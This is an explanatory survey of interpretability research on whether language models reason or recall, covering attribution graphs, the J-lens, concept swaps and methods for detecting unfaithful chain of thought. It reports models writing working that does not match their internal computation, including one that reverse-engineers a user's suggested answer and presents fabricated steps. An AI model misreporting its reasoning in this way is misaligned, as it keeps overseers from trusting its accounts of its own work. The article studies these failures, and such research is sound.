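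Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried to test frontier models directly by deleting one written step at a time. On GSM8K, this changed the answer 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini reasons genuinely and that the other two models' written steps are mostly decorative.

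The data give reason to doubt the o4-mini result. When labeling reviews as positive or negative, o4-mini recovered its original answer from a single step only 1.6% of the time, although guessing would succeed about half the time. Kimi K2.5 scored 3% on the same task without a chain of thought. Results so far below chance suggest that many responses were blank, were refusals, or were misread by the scoring software.

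Because OpenAI and Anthropic keep these models' raw chains of thought private, the deleted steps must have come from the explanation in the visible response. A model that has already solved a problem in its hidden reasoning doesn't need that explanation, so a low score for GPT-5.4 is weak evidence about whether it used the hidden text.

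## Tracing the internal steps behind one answer

Editing the chain of thought can't show whether a model remembered "radon" or worked it out internally. That requires evidence from the model's activations, and the best evidence comes from changing them.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". The procedure is then:

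1. Run the model on the Oakland sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas sentence, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.
3. Compare the result with the two ordinary runs.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

To score a patch, let S be the model's score for "Sacramento" minus its score for "Austin":

effect = (S_patched − S_Dallas) / (S_Oakland − S_Dallas)

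An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means the model now prefers Sacramento as strongly as it does with the Oakland prompt. If S is −6 for Dallas, 6 for Oakland and 3 after the patch, the effect is 0.75. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used this kind of intervention when they replaced the activations at "Wug" with those for "Blick".

A large effect shows where the model holds information that affects the answer, but not what the information is. A patch at the word "Dallas" replaces everything stored there, so the switch to Sacramento could come from information about the city, the state or both. Patching is also slow. With 32 layers and a ten-token sentence, testing every token at every layer takes 320 runs, and testing individual neurons takes far more. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ADAG*. Gradients measure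 how fast the output changes with each internal value, and software can compute them for every part of the model at once.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which of a model's internal parts contributed to one answer, and by how much. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

They begin by replacing the parts that are hard to read. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The researchers therefore train a transcoder, a second network that receives the same input as the feed-forward part and learns to predict its output. It has many more units than the original, called features, but only a few are active at a time. If x is the residual stream at a layer, the feature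 activations are:

a = JumpReLU(W x)

W holds learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones, so the predicted output of layer ℓ is the sum of contributions from features in layers 1 to ℓ. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active at each token.

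Next, the researchers run one prompt. Goodfire distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the transcoder's predictions, from a local replacement model, which also adds an error term at each layer and position to correct for what the predictions missed. Attribution graphs use the local version. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention weights and normalization scaling factors at their original values. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts.

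The contribution of a source feature s to a target t is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to an "Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the "Austin" feature. The graph has an arrow for each such contribution, as well as arrows from the prompt's tokens and the error terms.

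Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each contribution, scale the contributions into each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here A covers direct connections, A² covers paths with two arrows, and so on. If Texas supplies 0.4 of the input to the "Austin" feature, which supplies 0.5 of the input to the final answer, that path has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Keeping only the nodes that most influence the answer typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

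To label a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and look at which next tokens it makes more likely. They then group related features by hand. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter, D, mattered there.

The finished graph describes the substitute model, so the path it shows is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, usually by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, or add features from another prompt. They then check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen.

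### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas features and this second group then activated features that promote "Austin".

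The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a shortcut that works alongside the two-step path.

The researchers chose their feature labels and groups before testing them in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capitals group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The same kind of swap worked for places that are not US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention.

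The swap is the best evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a shortcut from Dallas to Austin should still have answered "Austin". The swap is also more specific than patching the whole activation, since it changes only the features for the state. It doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run, because the researchers set the strength of the California features themselves.

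Arora and colleagues found a similar path in Llama 3.1 8B by tracing its neurons directly, without a transcoder. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group of neurons related to capital cities changed its answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had stopped after the first step. Switching off a group related to Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of Oklahoma City, to 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, perhaps because of a shortcut or because other neurons also carried information about Texas.

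The model recalls Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas. Each step is recall, but using the result of the first in the second is reasoning. Like the Tesla question, this involves no search, but it takes more than remembering one sentence. A direct association that also favours Austin operates at the same time. For this prompt, then, the model both reasons and recalls.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is easier to study than geography because researchers can test a feature on every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded exactly when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku did two main calculations in parallel:

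- One estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The traced path has no separate step for carrying the 1, and almost none of the features represent the complete answer before the last layers.

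Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit calculation but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That answer would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence that the two calculations are separate is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of those digits.

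Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The model's explanation describes a valid way to add the numbers, but not the one it used. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process.

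The model gave this explanation after a one-word answer, so we can learn little from it about sums that a model works out in writing before answering.

The addition case mixes recall and calculation more closely than the Dallas one. The model seems to get the final 5 from 6 and 9 as if looking it up in a memorized table of one-digit sums. But it combined that digit with an estimate of the sum, so it could reach an answer without having seen it before. It also used the same 6 + 9 feature in very different texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There, the model appeared to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, to predict the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

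A model that adds this way could pass a test that changes the numbers in a problem, although it has not memorized the whole sum and does not use the method taught in schools.

### Using graphs to check written reasoning

The same study compared the model's written calculations with its internal computation. In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate internally, and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and then writing 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine.

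When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to match. This test doesn't require access to activations, but the graph helps explain how the suggested answer affected the working.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, automated a related check on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They built a graph for each written step and measured properties such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step was correct. The tasks were true-or-false (Boolean) expressions, arithmetic expressions and the school math problems in GSM8K.

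The table gives the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50. The last column shows how many correct steps the graph classifier would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
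| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

The arithmetic result is strong, but on GSM8K the classifier would raise far too many false alarms to be useful at that threshold. Classifiers also transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.8 on Boolean expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, so the signs of error seem to differ by task.

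On arithmetic, the shape of the graph mattered less than how active and influential its features were. Removing all the measures of how the nodes connect lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measures of feature activity and influence lowered it to 88.3.

In one example, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 correctly but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, without first adding the remaining 7. Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These interventions show that particular features contributed to two mistakes, but not that the classifier's signals generally cause errors. The researchers also say the method requires too much computation for routine use.

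A correct step can still be unfaithful, so checking whether the text matches the computation is a different task from catching errors. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) attempted this check in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, using the same Llama model. To save computation, they traced only a few informative tokens in each sentence. They converted the resulting graphs into one set of vectors and the model's activations on the written sentences into another, then measured the distance between the two. They counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance exceeded a threshold.

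The method was right 69% of the time on logic questions, 78% on questions about common misconceptions, and 77% to 78% on algebra and biology questions. A language model that judged only the text was 16 to 17 percentage points less accurate on the first two sets and about 3 to 8 points less accurate on the others.

It is less clear what the method detects, because its accuracy measures agreement with human judgments of the text. People assigned the correct labels by reading the chains of thought and looking for signs such as reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen, but they couldn't see whether the model used the steps it wrote. Shen and colleagues also trained the system to produce large distances for the examples that people had labelled unfaithful. To test the method against known internal computation, researchers would need a model whose way of reaching answers they had established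 independently.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The Dallas and addition cases show that such computations can occur in a model, but not how often they do.

The replacement models are also inaccurate. Without error terms, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The test was harder because they had excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. Adding error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms or trace where they came from. When a request for malware was written with scrambled letters and odd capitals, nearly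 all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the graph didn't show why the model refused.

The graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. This is accurate enough to suggest experiments but not to replace them. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

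A different problem is that the method fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the first. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features on the tokens following "(B)" but didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Many tests of faithfulness use multiple-choice questions, so this gap affects the cases where a graph would be most useful. The same problem arises when a model repeats a name from earlier in the text, as in completing "Aunt" with "Sally".

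A graph normally shows only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, for instance, features for familiar names suppress others that lead the model to say it can't answer. Explaining a made-up answer about a familiar person would require showing what suppressed these "can't answer" features.

More than one graph can fit the same behaviour. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The first graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which did not appear in the second. If these features reinforce each other in the original model, the second graph, though simpler, is misleading.

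The number of arrows in a graph is weak evidence of how many steps the model took. A cross-layer feature can write directly to much later layers, and the penalty on active features favors explanations that use fewer of them, so training could replace a two-step path with a direct one. The Dallas result is better supported because the swap changed the original model's answer and Arora and colleagues found a similar path with a different method.

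### Automatic labelling

Labelling a graph by hand takes one to two hours, which limits how many prompts researchers can study. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini instead. It described each feature in Gemma 2 2B from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes, then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

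On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the system found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the features were present but the system missed them, and in the last they were absent from the pruned graph. GPT-5 mini was given the question and the model's likely answers, so it might have labelled a vague group "Texas" based on those rather than on the features. Patel and colleagues therefore tested the groups in Gemma itself. Suppressing them made the correct answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, as expected if the labels were right. This extends the two-step result beyond a single chosen example, though only for one kind of question.

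They also compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a group's description, another language model had to pick out texts that activated the group's features. It was right 81.8% of the time for the human groups and 81.7% to 84.2% of the time for the automatic ones, where guessing would score 50%. But on arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure. A label such as "numbers" can be accurate but too broad to distinguish a feature for sums ending in 5 from one for sums near 92. The system ignores each feature's layer, its position in the text and its connections to other features, all of which people use when they read a graph.

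Arora and colleagues' system groups neurons by which words in the prompt activate them and which next tokens they promote or suppress. A language model then labels each group. To score a label, a second model tries to predict the neurons' behaviour from it. For the effects on next tokens, predictions from the system's labels had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real values, compared with 0.65 for predictions from a human expert's labels. For the words that activate the neurons, both sets of labels did equally well. The researchers still had to choose the number of groups.

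They also tried the system on a prompt with no known circuit, in which a user in a hurry asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses. One group of neurons responded mainly to the word "pills", and its label linked it to safety warnings. Switching this group off raised the harmful-advice rate to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. Another group responded to the word "ridiculous", the user's description of the model's earlier advice. Doubling that group's activity raised the harmful-advice rate to 90%.

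Automatic labels make it practical to study hundreds of graphs, but they can't restore what tracing has left out. Arora and colleagues' system doesn't explain why attention moves information between particular words, and it can't better describe an error term whose contents are unknown. Finding unexpected mechanisms also remains difficult. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. The researchers reviewed the top ten by hand and judged two worth reporting.

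## Reading unspoken intermediate steps from activations

Attribution graphs are slow to label by hand, and each one covers a single answer. Quicker methods turn a single activation into words, so they can show an unspoken step such as "Texas" directly. But a word found this way may be a by-product that the model never uses, so the most informative experiments also include a causal intervention.

### The logit lens

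The simplest method applies the model's last operation early. To get the token scores, or logits, the model normalizes the final-layer vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. The logit lens does the same to the vector h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

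*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives an example of the logit lens applied to Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15, the lens showed continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The unspoken step, "spider", appeared only after layer 26, as did "legs", and "eight" appeared at layer 29. Layers change the format of information as well as adding to it, so the logit lens, which uses a matrix made for the final layer, often produces gibberish when applied to an early one.

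### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) correct for this change of format with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is designed to measure what an activation usually makes the model say, now or later.

Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer ℓ and token position t by a small amount δ. The later layers carry the change forward, so the final-layer vector also changes, both at position t and at later positions t′. For a small δ, the effect is roughly proportional:

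change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian matrix. If each vector contains d numbers, the matrix has d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the final vector changes with respect to the j-th number in the earlier vector.

On a single prompt, this matrix mixes a concept's general tendency to make the model say a word with whatever the model is doing with the concept at that moment. In a question about legs, for example, strengthening "spider" might mostly make "eight" more likely. In a story it might favour "web". Averaging over many contexts removes most of these particular uses and leaves the general tendency to say "spider":

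J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here E is the average over 1,000 varied prompts, over every starting position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. The result is one matrix for each layer, which researchers can apply to any activation from that layer:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the J-lens ranks tokens in the same order as the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token.

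On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" was the J-lens's top word at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed any sign of it. At layer 25, the J-lens's top words shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a separate map at each layer to predict the model's final output, so it predicts that output well but is poor at finding intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model had to think of Mars and answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found the steps most reliably in all six, though only slightly more reliably than the logit lens on two-step questions.

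J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens can't read them.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether a model uses a concept that the lens has found, Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. Let V be a matrix with two columns, the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each vector in an activation h:

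c = V⁺h

The swap exchanges these two amounts:

h_new = h + V( σ(c) − c )

Here σ swaps the two numbers in c. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", then c = (5, 1) and σ(c) = (1, 5). The swap subtracts four times the spider vector, adds four times the ant vector, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations at every token position, it answered "6". Neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

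They then ran 50 two-step factual prompts of this kind, each time swapping the true intermediate concept for a random one from the same category. The swap made Claude Haiku 4.5 give the answer that matched the replacement on 54% of prompts, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on 70% each.

The swap might work only because spiders are associated with the number eight and ants with six, so that the spider vector already contains a little of "8" and the ant vector a little of "6". Swapping the animals would then insert the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. If the concept swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves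 its number of legs.

A second experiment also counts against the explanation that the inserted vector carries the answer itself. Replacing "France" with "China" in the model's activations changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. It's hard to see how one vector could insert all three answers and produce the right one for each question unless the model was using "China" to look them up.

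Swaps often failed in the wider version of this experiment, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question about each. Swaps at normal strength worked in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the number-word swaps did. Most failures came where the original concept had barely registered in the lens. A failed swap doesn't show that the model skipped the step. For small numbers, the model may do the computation in some other part of the activation, or it may represent "three" along a direction that doesn't line up with the vector for the token "three".

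### Sums and rhymes

The spider question has one hidden step. For a longer chain, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It correctly answered 49 without writing out any steps. The J-lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 8% further on, and 49 only in the last few layers.

To test whether the model used the numbers at those layers, they changed each number at one layer at a time. To replace 21, the first intermediate result, they took the average activation from sums where that result was some other value, subtracted the average from sums where it was 21, and added the difference. This changed the final answer around the 71% mark but not much earlier or later. The same procedure worked for 42 at about 79%, and for 49 only near the end. The timing of each step therefore matched the lens readings, even though the intervention used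 no J-lens vectors.

Replacing 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5's activations changed the most likely answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In each case, the model applied the operations that remained after the replaced number. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" gave 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. These results are some of the clearest evidence in the literature that a model can carry out a sequence of steps in one forward pass, with each step using the result of the last.

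For the first addition, by contrast, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, even though the lens showed the result, 21. This suggests that the model added the two numbers using parts of the activation that the J-lens doesn't cover.

Hidden steps can also concern words the model has yet to write. Lindsey and colleagues had found with attribution graphs that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it starts the line that will end with it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5 with a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned ending to choose the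 words before it.

A model can do arithmetic while it writes about something else. Sonnet was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. It copied the sentence, and in the middle of the word "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". The copied text contained no sign of the calculation.

### How much of the activation matters

A J-lens vector is only a small part of what an activation holds about a concept. To compare the vector's effect with that of the rest, Gurnee and colleagues built a fuller representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the activations from prompts with different indirect references to China and different questions about it, then subtracted the average across all the concepts.

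They split this vector into two parts: its closest match among sums of 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights, and the remainder. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the full vector's variance. They then swapped concepts on 90 two-step prompts, using one part at a time.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
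|---|---|
| Two J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the full vector | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The smaller part had more than twice the effect of the larger one. The last row suggests that even the 28% came mostly through the J-space, with later layers using the information outside it to work out the concept again and write it back in. However, holding the J-space part at its original value also keeps the original concept at full strength, and competition between that concept and the new one could explain some of the fall from 28% to 6%.

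### What a model can do without it

If a model uses the J-space for hidden steps, removing it should damage some abilities more than others. At each token position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the activation across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any token the model was about to say, because removing those would have blocked the answer rather than the reasoning.

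With the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, most of its next-token predictions changed much less, and it still wrote fluently. Where predictions changed, they tended to become more generic and to stop reflecting something the model had inferred from context, such as the topic of a medical paper.

Across 14 tasks, the model did about as well as before on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, labelling a text's sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse on analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, where it did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school arithmetic problems was much less affected when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, as the theory of chain of thought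 would predict.

The task results don't quite fit Gurnee and colleagues' description of the division as one between flexible and automatic processing. Performance fell sharply on TriviaQA, though many of its trivia questions need only a single recalled fact. Most of the tasks where performance held up let the model choose from options or copy from a passage, while most of those where it fell required words that weren't in the prompt. The division might therefore be partly between selecting an answer and producing one. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

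Their more controlled experiments hold the information constant and change only the task. They gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question that followed. Asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

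The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, including the one where swapping it did nothing. Seeing a word in the lens therefore doesn't mean that the model is using it for the task. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how many characters a line contained, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. The model must have been tracking the width in both cases.

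Anthropic invited outside comments on these claims, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The first is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that the brain has a "global workspace", a small store whose contents are available to many otherwise separate processes. They accept that the contents of the J-space are generally available in this way, and they find the Spanish experiment especially telling. Availability helps distinguish reasoning from recall because an intermediate "spider" could be used to answer other questions about spiders, whereas a stored association between "web-spinning animal" and "eight" could not.

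The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache were less sure that information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as their theory says it does in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues responded by testing a blend of the input vectors for two country names. In early layers the activation reflected the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model it settled close to one country or the other. The part of the activation outside the J-space did the same slightly later and less sharply, so the effect isn't unique to the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache also doubted that 25 active vectors meant 25 separate ideas, since many of the words overlap in meaning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of them at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

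Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In the same commentary, Nanda calls the evidence for a store of intermediate results compelling but is not convinced of every detail about its structure, and expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives.

### Can a model report what is in its activations?

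The J-lens picks out directions that tend to make a model say certain words, so changing them should affect what the model says. A harder test is whether a model can name a concept when asked about its internal state, without having already said the word.

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that a researcher might have injected a "thought" into its activations, and asked what it detected. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, then looked at which word the model was most likely to produce next. When nothing had been injected, that word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt, which suggested that the model was drawing on whatever was in the J-space at that point.

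They then added the J-lens vector for another word, such as "lightning", to every token of the user's message. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials. The word did not appear earlier in the reply, so the injection wasn't simply forcing the model to say it. The researchers also split a fuller representation of each concept in two, as they had for "China". Injecting the part inside the J-space led the model to name the concept almost as often as injecting the J-lens vector did. The part outside rarely had this effect, even at several times the strength.

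The reports also depended on a small set of attention heads. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best transmit J-lens vectors cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower the rate.

So a model's statement about its internal state can depend on that state, not only on the conversation's text. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can detect interference, because the reply began with a claim that interference had occurred. The answer "elephant" also shows that a model in this position will name something even without an injection.

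Naming a concept is also much easier than explaining a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. The example of adding 4 and 17 suggests that this may be because models can report only what is in the J-space, which contains the result of an addition but not the process. A model could then report the 21 correctly, but its account of how it got there would be a guess. Dehaene and colleagues note that people, similarly, often invent reasons for their own choices, but caution that the evidence for language models is still limited.

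Gurnee and colleagues also asked models to describe their own experience. Removing the J-space made these descriptions more detached and mechanical, but it did the same to the models' descriptions of how another person might feel on opening an unexpected letter. The removal therefore affects how the models write about experience in general, so the result is weak evidence that their self-descriptions were accurate.

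### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can show only concepts that fit in a single token. For "photosynthesis" its closest output was "phot", and for "blackmail" it was "black". It also lists words without the relations between them, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a method they call a template lens to find vectors for whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that would naturally continue with that word but stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average over all the words, and adjusted for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. This gave them a vector for "Tchaikovsky", a word that takes several tokens. Replacing it with the vector for "Beethoven"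 changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Making the same swap with the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change.

The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of an intermediate step, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

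### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in free text, without a fixed vocabulary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the estimate is close to the original, the paragraphs must have carried much of the activation's information.

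Let h be an activation from the model under study, and let z be a description that the verbalizer, AV, writes for it. The reconstructor, AR, turns z back into a vector. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare L with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

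Variance explained is 0 when the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 when it is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The autoencoders published for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

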